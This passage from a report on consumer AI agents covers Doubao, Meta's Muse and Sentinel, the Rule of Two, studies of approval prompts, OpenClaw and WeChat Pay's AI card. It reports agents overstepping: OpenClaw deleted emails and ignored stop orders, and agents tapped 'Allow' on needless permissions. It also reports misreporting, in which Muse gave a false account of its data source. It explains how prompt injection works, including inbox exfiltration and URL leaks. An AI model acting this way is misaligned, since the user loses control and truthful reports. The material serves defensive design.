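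ByteDance moved partly in the same direction. At the July trade fair, China Newsweek learned that the NaviX Ultra would rely more on agreed connections, in which an app either offers selected functions to the phone's agent or has its own agent answer the phone agent's requests. The consumer release still kept simulated taps as a beta feature, according to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma Tong, 2026). Agreed connections are faster and expose less of the screen, but they require the app owner's agreement. ByteDance had reason to keep simulated taps because they can work in almost any app.

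### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon took a similar dispute to court. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Before Comet launched, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

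At first the court accepted that the platform's consent was necessary. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts this reasoning. A 2016 appeals ruling for Facebook, summarised by the legal publisher Mondaq, supported it by allowing a platform to revoke an outside company's access even when users had willingly shared their logins.

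The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold within days and overturned it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court held that Perplexity did not itself "access" Amazon's computers through the assistant. The court regarded the assistant as a tool that users operate, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that welcomed the decision. Perplexity's servers did send the assistant instructions, but the judges did not think this gave the company enough control to count as accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose users to criminal liability.

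Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling favours delegation on only one legal question. The judges confined it to the facts before them and set no general principles for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. Amazon may have other claims, and it doesn't have to make its site work with Comet just because the ban on Perplexity was lifted. Tencent didn't need an injunction to block the Doubao phone's agent, because it could use WeChat's own security controls.

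The missing label matters in both countries. A shop or bank needs to recognise an agent to check for fraud and settle disputes properly, but once it can do that, it can also shut out a competitor's agent. Developers will be reluctant to identify their agents as long as doing so gets them blocked, but platforms have good reason to distrust unidentified agents.

### Security and competition

Blocking the Doubao phone made its users safer in some respects. It kept pictures of their WeChat conversations off ByteDance's servers, at least when they didn't use the assistant in WeChat at all. It also limited what a prompt injection could do, since an instruction hidden in a chat message can't reach a banking app through an agent that is blocked from both apps. Banks had the same concerns, even though they had no super-app to protect.

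But security doesn't explain all the refusals. Tencent's list includes the music app Kugou, where an assistant that plays the wrong song does little harm. DeepSeek and Kimi, two AI apps that compete with Doubao, also refused. ByteDance's protocol would have let a company close its payment and chat pages and leave the rest open. The list doesn't include reasons, but the ZTE employee told China Newsweek that internet companies didn't want anyone else to control the entry point to their services, since a user who orders through an assistant no longer sees their advertisements and recommendations. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of a similar motive.

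Whatever the motive, the block benefits Tencent's own agent, Xiaowei. Xiaowei can search WeChat's mini-programs for a restaurant and take the user as far as the payment page, while Doubao can't operate WeChat at all. If Xiaowei proposes an expensive restaurant, the user can't ask Doubao to search the same mini-programs for a cheaper one. Tencent could allow that comparison and keep most of the security benefit if it let outside agents that identify themselves search and book, but kept them out of chats and left payment to the user.

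## Meta's Muse: a separate permission checker and a dispute over private messages

Meta launched its agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, for adults only. Because Meta owns WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, Muse doesn't need a competitor's approval to work with them. On other companies' services, it is an outside agent, as Doubao is in WeChat. A separate program called Sentinel decides whether Muse may carry out the actions it proposes. Meta designed Sentinel to limit the damage a mistaken or hijacked agent can do. About two weeks after the launch, a journalist complained that Muse had read text messages he had refused to let it see. His complaint raised a different problem, which was whether users can tell what their agent has read.

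### What Muse can reach

People give Muse tasks in its own app or in a WhatsApp chat, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. Muse works in its own web browser and through connectors, which link it to services such as email. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes ready-made connectors to outside services and to Instagram and Facebook. Muse can also write its own connectors for services with a suitable interface. Sheasha is a vice-president in Meta's AI division, so this is the company's own account.

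In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) that resembles the dinner for five, Muse suggests a menu for a dinner party and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. Nothing in the post suggests that chatting with Muse in WhatsApp also gives it access to the user's other WhatsApp conversations.

Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number, which hides the user's real card details from the shop and from Muse. Most people can use Muse for free, and heavier users can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The technology news site SiliconANGLE puts the free allowance at 100 million tokens a week, or about 400 million characters. Muse has no ads, though Meta is exploring ways to earn money from purchases.

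Other companies can still refuse to deal with Muse. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A user who asked Muse to book the dinner through Resy could lose both the reservation and their account.

### Whether Meta can see the data

Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that other users' agents can't reach. The machine stores the user's files, data from connected services and the logins for those services. It sends text to Meta's language model for processing and also sends out technical data about how the system is working.

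At launch, Meta could technically look inside a user's virtual machine, although its policy forbade this, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta may also use people's queries to its models unless they turn that off. It promises not to share conversations or the machine's contents with its advertising systems, but users have no obvious way to check this.

Meta planned to release a more private version, called Muse Confidential VM, before the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta couldn't open it. This would be an improvement, since users would no longer have to rely on Meta's policy alone. But the language model has to read the text to answer, so users' privacy would also depend heavily on whether the same protection covers the text during that processing.

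### One invitation, step by step

Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026. Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended with their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Outside security researchers also found problems before the launch, through a private programme that paid them to look for flaws. Meta says it strengthened the system's security in response. The company designed Muse assuming that the agent will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the material it reads.

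Suppose the user has connected an email account and asks Muse to invite the four friends. An email to Maria would go through roughly these steps:

1. Muse sends the request to the language model. Separate safety software inspects the request and the model's response for signs of prompt injection and other dangers.
2. The model proposes the email. Muse can't send it alone, because it runs in a closed-off part of the virtual machine and never sees the email password.
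3. Sentinel, which runs apart from Muse on the same machine, checks the proposed action against the user's permissions. It can allow the action, block it or ask the user.
4. Sending an email is one of the actions Meta treats as sensitive, so the user gets an approval prompt.
5. If the user accepts, the system uses the stored login to send the email, still without showing it to Muse.
6. The email appears in an audit trail, a record of what Muse has done and plans to do.

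The separation matters most when an attack succeeds. An attacker who gained administrator rights inside Muse's part of the machine would not have them in the rest of it, where Sentinel and the stored passwords are. The attacker could make Muse propose almost anything, but Sentinel or the user would still have to approve it.

For the same reason, the approval prompt has to come from Sentinel, not Muse. A restaurant's web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. If Muse wrote the prompt, it could ask "Shall I confirm the table?" and treat a yes as permission to forward the inbox. It could also falsely report that the user had agreed. Sentinel can base its question on the action Muse actually requested, and it receives the user's answer directly.

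The permission prompt can still leave out details the user needs. If it shows only "Send email to Maria", the user can't tell which Maria will receive the email, or that it mentions another friend's allergy. Sentinel may also make mistakes. Meta calls it an agent, and if it relies on a language model for some decisions, a cleverly worded request might mislead it too.

Users can let Muse read their email but not send any. Axios reports that they can also restrict a permission to one service, task, transaction or period of time. For the dinner, a user might allow a single payment of up to 120 euros to one restaurant, valid until Friday. An attacker who hijacked Muse could then misuse at most 120 euros, and only by paying that restaurant. A standing permission to pay restaurants would put much more money at risk.

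However, narrow permissions mean more requests for the user's approval. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving without thinking, which is called approval fatigue. To avoid this, Muse carries out lower-risk tasks without asking once the user has authorised them.

### The Rule of Two

Ten months before the launch, Meta had published a simple test of how much freedom an agent should have. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", meaning large language models. Until developers can reliably detect it, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

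- **A:** it processes text from untrustworthy sources.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside world.

A session here means a stretch of work in which the agent keeps the same text in view. If a job needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check.

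Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant. A spam message contains an instruction to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack works only because the assistant reads the spam (A), can open the inbox (B) and can send email (C). The developer can prevent the attack by restricting any one of these. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

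An agent with access to messages and payments has all three properties by default. Strangers can write to its user, the chats and the wallet are private, and it exists to send messages and spend money. By Meta's own rule it therefore needs supervision. But the rule applies to each session, so a developer can split a job into parts and remove one property from some of them. The dinner could work like this:

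| Step | Properties at first | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the guests | A and B | Nothing, since the agent only reads |
| Find a date | A, B and C | Drop A: the user names three evenings, and the agent sends a standard invitation without reading the chats |
| Choose a restaurant | A, B and C | Drop B: a new session gets only the date, the number of guests, the price range and any dietary needs |
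| Book the table | A, B and C | Drop B: the same session fills in the booking, and the user types the name and phone number |
| Pay the bill | A, B and C | Keep all three: the user checks the payee and the 120 euros |
| Collect the shares | A, B and C | Drop A: the agent sees the amounts and accounts but not the notes that friends attach to transfers |

Searching for a restaurant has property C because a web address can carry information. A malicious page could contain an instruction to open an address that ends with the user's phone number. If the agent followed it, the page's owner would receive the number. In its travel-agent example, Meta guards against this by barring the agent from visiting addresses that the agent has put together itself.

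The original dinner involves ten actions that affect other people: four invitations, a booking, a payment and four requests for money. If the agent had all three properties throughout, the user would have to approve all ten. With the changes in the table, the rule would require approval only for the payment. The user loses some convenience, because the agent no longer works out from the chats who is free on which evening.

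The split helps only if the sessions are truly separate. If the restaurant session returns a paragraph of text, a hidden instruction could travel with it into the session that has access to the wallet. Returning only a price and the restaurant's number in a directory would be safer. Muse's long-term memory creates a similar risk, because something it picked up from a malicious page could reappear in a later session. This risk may become more important as the memory improves. In October 2026 Meta presented its Muse Wonder models, which help agents remember details and handle complex tasks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*).

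Deciding whose text to trust is also hard. Meta gives close friends as an example of trusted senders, but a friend may forward a scam or lose control of an account. In a messaging app, a stolen account might be the attacker's best way to manipulate the agent, since the agent would treat messages from that account as safe.

The rule deals only with the worst effects of prompt injection. Meta notes that it doesn't prevent ordinary agent mistakes, which would include inviting the wrong Maria, and that it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

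Muse doesn't follow the rule in its strictest form, because it has all three properties and can proceed without a new approval once the user has authorised a lower-risk task. In those cases Sentinel has to be the "other reliable check". In 2025 Meta still preferred human approval and conventional software restrictions, and said it would continue to research oversight by other agents. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that an earlier Muse Spark model was susceptible to prompt injection when it acted as an agent. Meta has since trained its models to be more aware of such attacks, but it evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved, since it offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single Muse user.

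### A suggestion based on private messages

The dispute over private messages began when Muse sent a notification to Jason Aten, a columnist for the American business magazine *Inc.* Moments earlier, Aten had been discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles. Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column and offered to put together research for it. It also pointed out a message from Aten's editor about having a column ready for Monday.

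Aten had not asked for this. "I never gave it permission to read my messages," he wrote in *Inc.*, as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* on 23 September. He remembered explicitly choosing not to give Muse access. When he asked how Muse knew about the conversation, it told him that it had read his notifications. That turned out to be false.

The complaint spread abroad within a week. *Un usuario de Mac denuncia que Muse de Meta leyó sus mensajes* (Europa Press, 2026) adds in its headline that the user had not given "explicit" permission. That is a weaker claim than Aten's, since someone who has not given permission may not have refused it either.

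Meta's vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, rejected the accusation that Muse had read the messages without the user's consent. According to Meta, Muse's Mac app can read them only if two settings are on, and the user controls both.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) describes testing part of this claim on his own Mac. He added test code to his own app, which, like Muse, runs without the restrictions that Apple places on many Mac apps. The code tried to open the database where the Messages app stores conversations, and macOS blocked it. An app can open that database only if the user has granted it Full Disk Access, a broad permission covering protected files across the computer. This is presumably one of the two settings Meta meant.

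Reece then tried having his app get another program with Full Disk Access to read the database. This made macOS show a further permission request, which he thought Aten would have noticed. He concluded that Muse probably doesn't read the database without permission. His tests make a secret bypass unlikely, but he ran them on his own computer and couldn't reconstruct what had happened on Aten's.

### Three failures that look alike

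Aten's memory and Meta's statement can both be honest. At least three things could have gone wrong, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest possibility is that a setting was on when Aten believed it was off. He might have granted Full Disk Access for another purpose, or changed a setting and forgotten. In that case macOS and Muse both worked as designed, and Meta would be right about the permission, but Aten still wouldn't have known it was active. A regular reminder such as "Muse can read your text messages" would easily fix this.

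The consent screens could also have confused Aten. If an app asks for access to messages on one screen and to the disk on another, a user could refuse the first request and grant the second without realising that the disk includes the messages. Apple names the macOS permission, but Meta decides when to ask for it and how to explain it. If a user refuses a request in Muse, that refusal should also override a broader permission in macOS. Whether Muse's screens misled Aten in this way is unknown, and finding out would require the exact screens he saw, in order.

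The third failure is that Muse gave a false account of its own access. This is the best supported of the three because it doesn't depend on what the settings were. Reece largely sides with Meta on the permission but still considers it clear that Muse made up its explanation about the notifications. If Muse read the messages with permission, it should have been able to name the Messages app as its source.

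TechRadar described this as lying, but a more ordinary explanation is that the model had no record of where the information came from. A language model writes an answer that fits the question and the text it is given. Without such a record in that text, it may produce a plausible source instead of answering that the source is unknown. Meta's safety report on the earlier Muse Spark model found low rates of deception. That result is compatible with Aten's experience, because a model can be wrong about its own access without being deceptive.

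A false explanation harms the user whether or not the model intended it. Asking the agent is the most natural way to find out what it has read, and someone who believes a false answer will check the wrong setting. Aten, for example, could have turned off Muse's access to his notifications and left its access to his messages unchanged.

Meta could fix this the way it fixed approval prompts, by not relying on the model. When Muse makes a suggestion, the app could display the source from a log that the model can't edit, such as "Messages, conversation with Stephen Robles, two minutes ago". The audit trail might already serve this purpose if it records what Muse reads as well as what it does. Such a log would have helped a lot in settling the dispute. Without one, Reece found it "really hard to go back in time and figure out exactly what went wrong".

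Later, in November, a Meta employee made a similar complaint. She reported that Muse had sent a reminder to her personal phone to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Jason Ma, *Fortune*, 2026) recounts the case. Muse could have done this without breaking Signal's encryption, which protects a message as it travels between phones but not from software that can read it once it arrives. The reminder could have come from a notification or from another device with access to the account, and the explanation may differ from the one in Aten's case.

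Both people found out that Muse had read the messages only because it made suggestions based on them. Without those suggestions, they would probably never have known. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent reads something its user believes is private.

### What a check on outgoing actions misses

Sentinel controls Muse's access to connected services and the internet, so it can keep Muse from reading a mailbox if the user hasn't allowed access. But Sentinel runs on the virtual machine in Meta's cloud, while Muse's Mac app runs on the user's computer. If macOS lets the app read text messages and the app passes them on, Muse may have the contents before it proposes any action for Sentinel to check.

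Muse also made its suggestion only to Aten, without sending an email, spending money or telling anyone else about his plans. A check for harmful actions would have had little reason to stop it. Sentinel would also have had little reason to stop the false explanation, because it judges whether an action fits the user's permissions, not whether Muse's statements to the user are true.

Private information can influence an action without appearing in it. Suppose Muse reads in an email that the user has just received a bonus, and then books a restaurant at 40 euros a head instead of 24. Sentinel checks a booking that the user has authorised and that doesn't mention the bonus. As with Xiaowei's choice of café, the user can approve the price without knowing why Muse chose the restaurant. To reveal the email's influence, the approval prompt would have to show what Muse had read before choosing.

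## Do approval prompts and stop commands work?

Muse's approval prompts, WeChat's payment cards and the Doubao phone's confirmation step all rely on the user to notice a wrong action and refuse it. Much of the evidence on whether people do so comes from programmers. The American AI company Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of approval prompts. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

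### What a 93% approval rate shows

If 99 of every 100 proposed actions were harmless, an attentive user would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. How people respond to dangerous actions matters more. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers were working on a test project and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic alternative.

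Many programmers avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases had both problems). For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

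The 93% approval rate comes from a coding tool and may not apply to consumer assistants such as Muse or Xiaowei. Programmers may see hundreds of prompts a day, many hard to interpret, and they can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Someone using an agent in a payment app would probably see fewer prompts, and "Pay 120 euros to this restaurant" is easier to judge than a system command. But a consumer may know less about how agents fail, and can't undo a payment or the harm a message does to a friendship the way a programmer can restore a file.

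Even programmers approve some kinds of request more often than others. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of plans. Plans contain more to disagree with, so closer attention doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, someone who skims ten separate prompts about a dinner might well read one plan that lists the guests, the restaurant and the price.

### Consumers supervising a simulated day

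Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, including an airport trip. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants worked with one of three designs:

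- They approved or refused every action.
- A language model reviewed each action and asked them only about the doubtful ones.
- They set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. They did far better than the coding testers, probably in part because Yan described each action in plain language and the session had only 18 prompts. Seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, and this high rate may also have kept participants alert. No real money or data was at risk.

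The model in the second design flagged all seven unrequested actions and three others, but participants still approved 46% of the seven.

The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking only 40%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested action and nothing the user needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, so it was reasonable to leave the decision for later. Yan argues that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but only postpones the decision.

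The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but setting them up took up much of the time saved. Yan later added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the original random sample gave similar results. The gap between the rules and approving every action was statistically reliable, but the gap with the model's review was not.

Participants reported high control in all three designs. A company therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to find out whether its prompts protect people.

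### When the agent answers the prompt itself

An agent that operates a phone by tapping, as Doubao does, can also answer permission requests meant for the phone's owner. When an app requests access to the microphone or contact list, Android shows a dialog, and the agent may tap "Allow" just to continue its task.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) measured how often this happens when no attacker is involved. The researchers gave four models 67 tasks in five Android apps and inserted an artificial permission request at the third step. They ran each task with four different requests, ranging from necessary to excessive, for a total of 1,072 trials. When the task was to set an alarm, for example, the clock app might ask to send notifications, which it needs in order to ring, or to use the microphone, so that the user could stop the alarm by voice.

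Of the four models tested, GPT-5 granted the fewest unnecessary permission requests (25.6%) and Gemini 3 Flash granted the most (69.2%). The app's name also strongly affected the models' decisions. During a calendar task, they granted a request from the calendar app in 26 of 32 trials, but granted the same request from a music app in none of 32. An app whose name fits the task may therefore get a permission it doesn't need.

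The researchers then told the models to work through each request and refuse anything not strictly necessary. Every model's approval rate fell to 1.5% or less for unnecessary requests, but it also fell to between 16% and 53% for necessary ones. A milder reminder worked well for Gemini, which still granted 94% of the necessary requests and only 22.7% of the others, but GPT-5 granted just 35% of the necessary ones. Newer models may do better, and five apps are a small sample. It is probably safest for the phone to accept only the owner's answers to these dialogs, though this would interrupt some tasks.

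### Five ways to decide

Asking for approval every time gives the user a chance to catch errors that no designer foresaw. The main drawback is the time and attention it takes. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, 40 prompts a day would take more than five minutes, not counting any effect of fatigue.

When an agent asks for approval based on risk, the user can focus on the actions that could do real harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them within the project need no review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the user authorised them. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases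 in which Claude had overstepped, missing 17%, or about nine. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some proposed code, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But in October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, so a design first used by programmers will reach other users. Other companies rely on similar checks. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that AI checks tended to be the only alternative to constant approval requests, and that users couldn't always control these checks.

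Muse already lets users grant access for a single task. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reuses an approval only within limits the user sets. If the user allowed messages to the four dinner guests, a message to a fifth person would trigger a new prompt. But the user has to set those limits before knowing what the task will need, and the agent can still send one of the four friends something tactless. The evidence from users is also limited, because the researchers tested the system with 16 people, 13 of whom already used AI agents at least weekly.

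Predicting the user's choice avoids more interruptions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations. A model then predicted each person's firm decisions (always share or never share) from their other answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 69% for a program that always shared. The model also shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person would have refused. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just a quarter of the requests.

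Accurately predicting users' decisions can also mean repeating their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed certain data, they shared it 78% of the time, and a system that learns from those answers will learn to overshare. The study also covered only access to data, and someone's willingness to share a calendar may be a poor guide to which payments they would approve.

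Fixed rules on data flows don't depend on the user's attention. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) used mandatory access control, in which software outside the model enforces rules that the agent can't change. Their system labels each tool and data source, tracks where information goes, and allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. It stopped every attack in their tests, and in most settings it rarely blocked anything harmless. But somebody has to write the rules, and a strict rule can block a useful flow, such as giving a restaurant the guests' phone numbers. The researchers also assumed that agents overstep only when an attacker makes them, so the tests show little about mistakes an agent makes on its own.

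Two possible errors in the dinner for five show how the designs differ:

| Design | The agent invites the wrong Maria | A malicious booking page gets the agent to send the guests' numbers to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The user can catch it if the prompt shows which Maria | The user can catch it if the prompt shows the recipient |
| Ask by risk level | Probably goes through, because an invitation looks routine | Probably triggers a prompt or a block |
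| Grant for one task | Goes through unless the user picked Maria from the contact list | Triggers a new prompt, because the recipient is outside the grant |
| Predict the user's choice | Goes through if the user usually allows invitations | Depends on the user's past answers |
| Fixed rules on data flows | Goes through, because the agent may use contacts to send messages | The rules block it if they bar unknown recipients |

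The automatic designs are better at enforcing boundaries than at detecting mistakes within them. If the user has more than one contact named Maria, only the user knows which one is coming to dinner. A good system would ask about that once and use the fixed rules to handle the stranger.

### Forty prompts a day

Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and 1% of the actions are wrong, which is an average of 0.4 wrong actions a day. If the user approves 93% of prompts regardless of what they contain, 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.372 wrong actions get through each day, or about one every 2.7 days. Assuming that users ignore the content of prompts is pessimistic, since most people would refuse at least some obvious errors.

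Now suppose the assistant asks about only the five riskiest actions and carries out the other 35 without asking. For illustration, the table uses two figures from the studies. Yan's participants approved 46% of flagged, unrequested actions, and Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real cases.

| Which wrong actions are among the five | Share the user approves | Carried out without asking | Approved by the user | Total per day |
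|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 93% | 0 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| All of them | 46% | 0 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| All but 17% | 46% | 0.068 | 0.153 | 0.221 |
| No more than chance would put there | 46% | 0.350 | 0.023 | 0.373 |

Asking less often always saves time, but it prevents errors only if the user reads the remaining prompts more carefully and risky actions are sorted well from safe ones. If the sorting is no better than chance, the result is as bad as when the user approves 93% of all 40 prompts.

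These totals count every error equally. If the five prompts include all the payments, the remaining errors will mostly be less harmful, and the harm to the user will fall by more than the totals suggest. Sorting by risk is most likely to miss actions that are ordinary in themselves but wrong in context, such as a friendly message to the whole group that mentions somebody's allergy, or several small payments that each look harmless.

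### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, found that she couldn't stop her AI agent from deleting her emails. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began to trash and archive hundreds of emails without waiting for her approval.

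Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes the chat that Yue posted. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to clear out old email. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware) reports that she ended the processes there by hand.

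Yue said that her instruction to wait was lost during compaction, while the agent carried on with the clean-up. Compaction happens when the chat and the emails fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The software then replaces older text with a shorter version. Tom's Hardware points out that an instruction saved in the agent's memory file would have survived.

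This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Yue had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told another user she might have missed one and hadn't yet worked that part out.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new orders. A likelier reason is the way OpenClaw recognised stop commands. Readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was built into the software, so the program could end the run without relying on the model's judgment. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for a test version numbered 24 February list "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" as new stop commands, so two of Yue's three orders were probably not recognised when she sent them. The new version still required the stop phrase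 to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might have failed even after the update.

OpenClaw passes a message that doesn't count as a stop command to the model like any other message. According to OpenClaw's documentation, commands already running will finish before the model sees a new message, and in some settings the message waits until the whole job ends. If a running command deletes a long list of emails, the model won't see the user's objection until they have been deleted. Yue was asking the model to stop, but she needed a command that would make the software stop it. The documentation may describe a later version than the one she used.

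A dependable stop button should work outside the model, as Meta's Sentinel does for approval prompts. It could immediately cut off the agent's access to the email account and the wallet, whatever the model was doing. Cutting off access should be easier for a platform agent, because one company can block its messages and payments together. With an agent like OpenClaw, a user who can't reach the computer may have to revoke access at each service separately.

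### Stopping and undoing

Even a perfect stop button prevents only what the agent hasn't yet done. If the user presses it halfway through the dinner arrangements, the remaining work depends on how far each action has gone:

| What the agent has done | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|
| Drafted an invitation | The user deletes the draft, and nobody else has seen it |
| Moved an email to the trash | The user restores it, if the trash has not been emptied |
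| Sent an invitation | The user may be able to withdraw it, but the friend may already have read it |
| Requested 24 euros from a friend | The user cancels the request and perhaps apologises |
| Transferred 120 euros to the wrong account | The recipient or the payment company has to return the money |
| Given a friend's phone number to a stranger | Nothing reliably undoes it |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners cared about whether they could undo an action as well as whether they had permitted it. How closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in the agent, and how much time and energy they had. An "undo" button could therefore make people less watchful, which is fine for a trashed email but dangerous if the button only appears to reverse a payment.

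For reversible actions, Yan suggests that the agent announce what it will do and go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. The user can still undo the action afterwards. This would work well for moving email to the trash, where it could replace dozens of prompts. But a countdown counts silence as consent, and the user may be asleep or have their phone in a pocket, so a transfer of 120 euros should wait for explicit approval.

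An agent can also leave hard-to-reverse steps until last. For the dinner, it could draft the four invitations and find a restaurant that allows free cancellation, then show the user the guests, date and price in one plan before it sends or pays anything. The user would have one decision to make, and could still change their mind without having to undo anything.

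## Paying through an agent: spending limits, confirmations and signed mandates

Users may never recover money that an agent sends to the wrong account, so wallet companies try to limit the loss before a payment goes out. WeChat Pay gives the agent a small balance of its own and asks the user to confirm each purchase. Google, Visa and Mastercard have published rules for signed records of what the user allowed. These measures work well against an agent that spends without permission, but they offer much less protection when the agent has persuaded the user to buy the wrong thing.

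### WeChat Pay's errand money

On 17 June 2026, WeChat Pay launched its AI card, a separate pot of money inside the user's WeChat balance. Zhang Jun, Tencent's head of public relations, compared it to giving somebody cash before sending them on an errand. The card first worked with WorkBuddy, Tencent's desktop agent for office work, and only on Macs.

Securities Times's *腾讯AI大动作！微信支付，新功能来了* (2026) describes the first use, buying a restaurant voucher from Meituan:

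1. The user opens a Meituan assistant in WorkBuddy and asks for good restaurant deals nearby.
2. WorkBuddy proposes a list based on the user's location and preferences, and the user picks one.
3. The user links the AI card and transfers money into it.
4. WorkBuddy starts the payment.
5. The user confirms on the phone, and WeChat Pay takes the money from the card.
6. The user shows the voucher at the restaurant.

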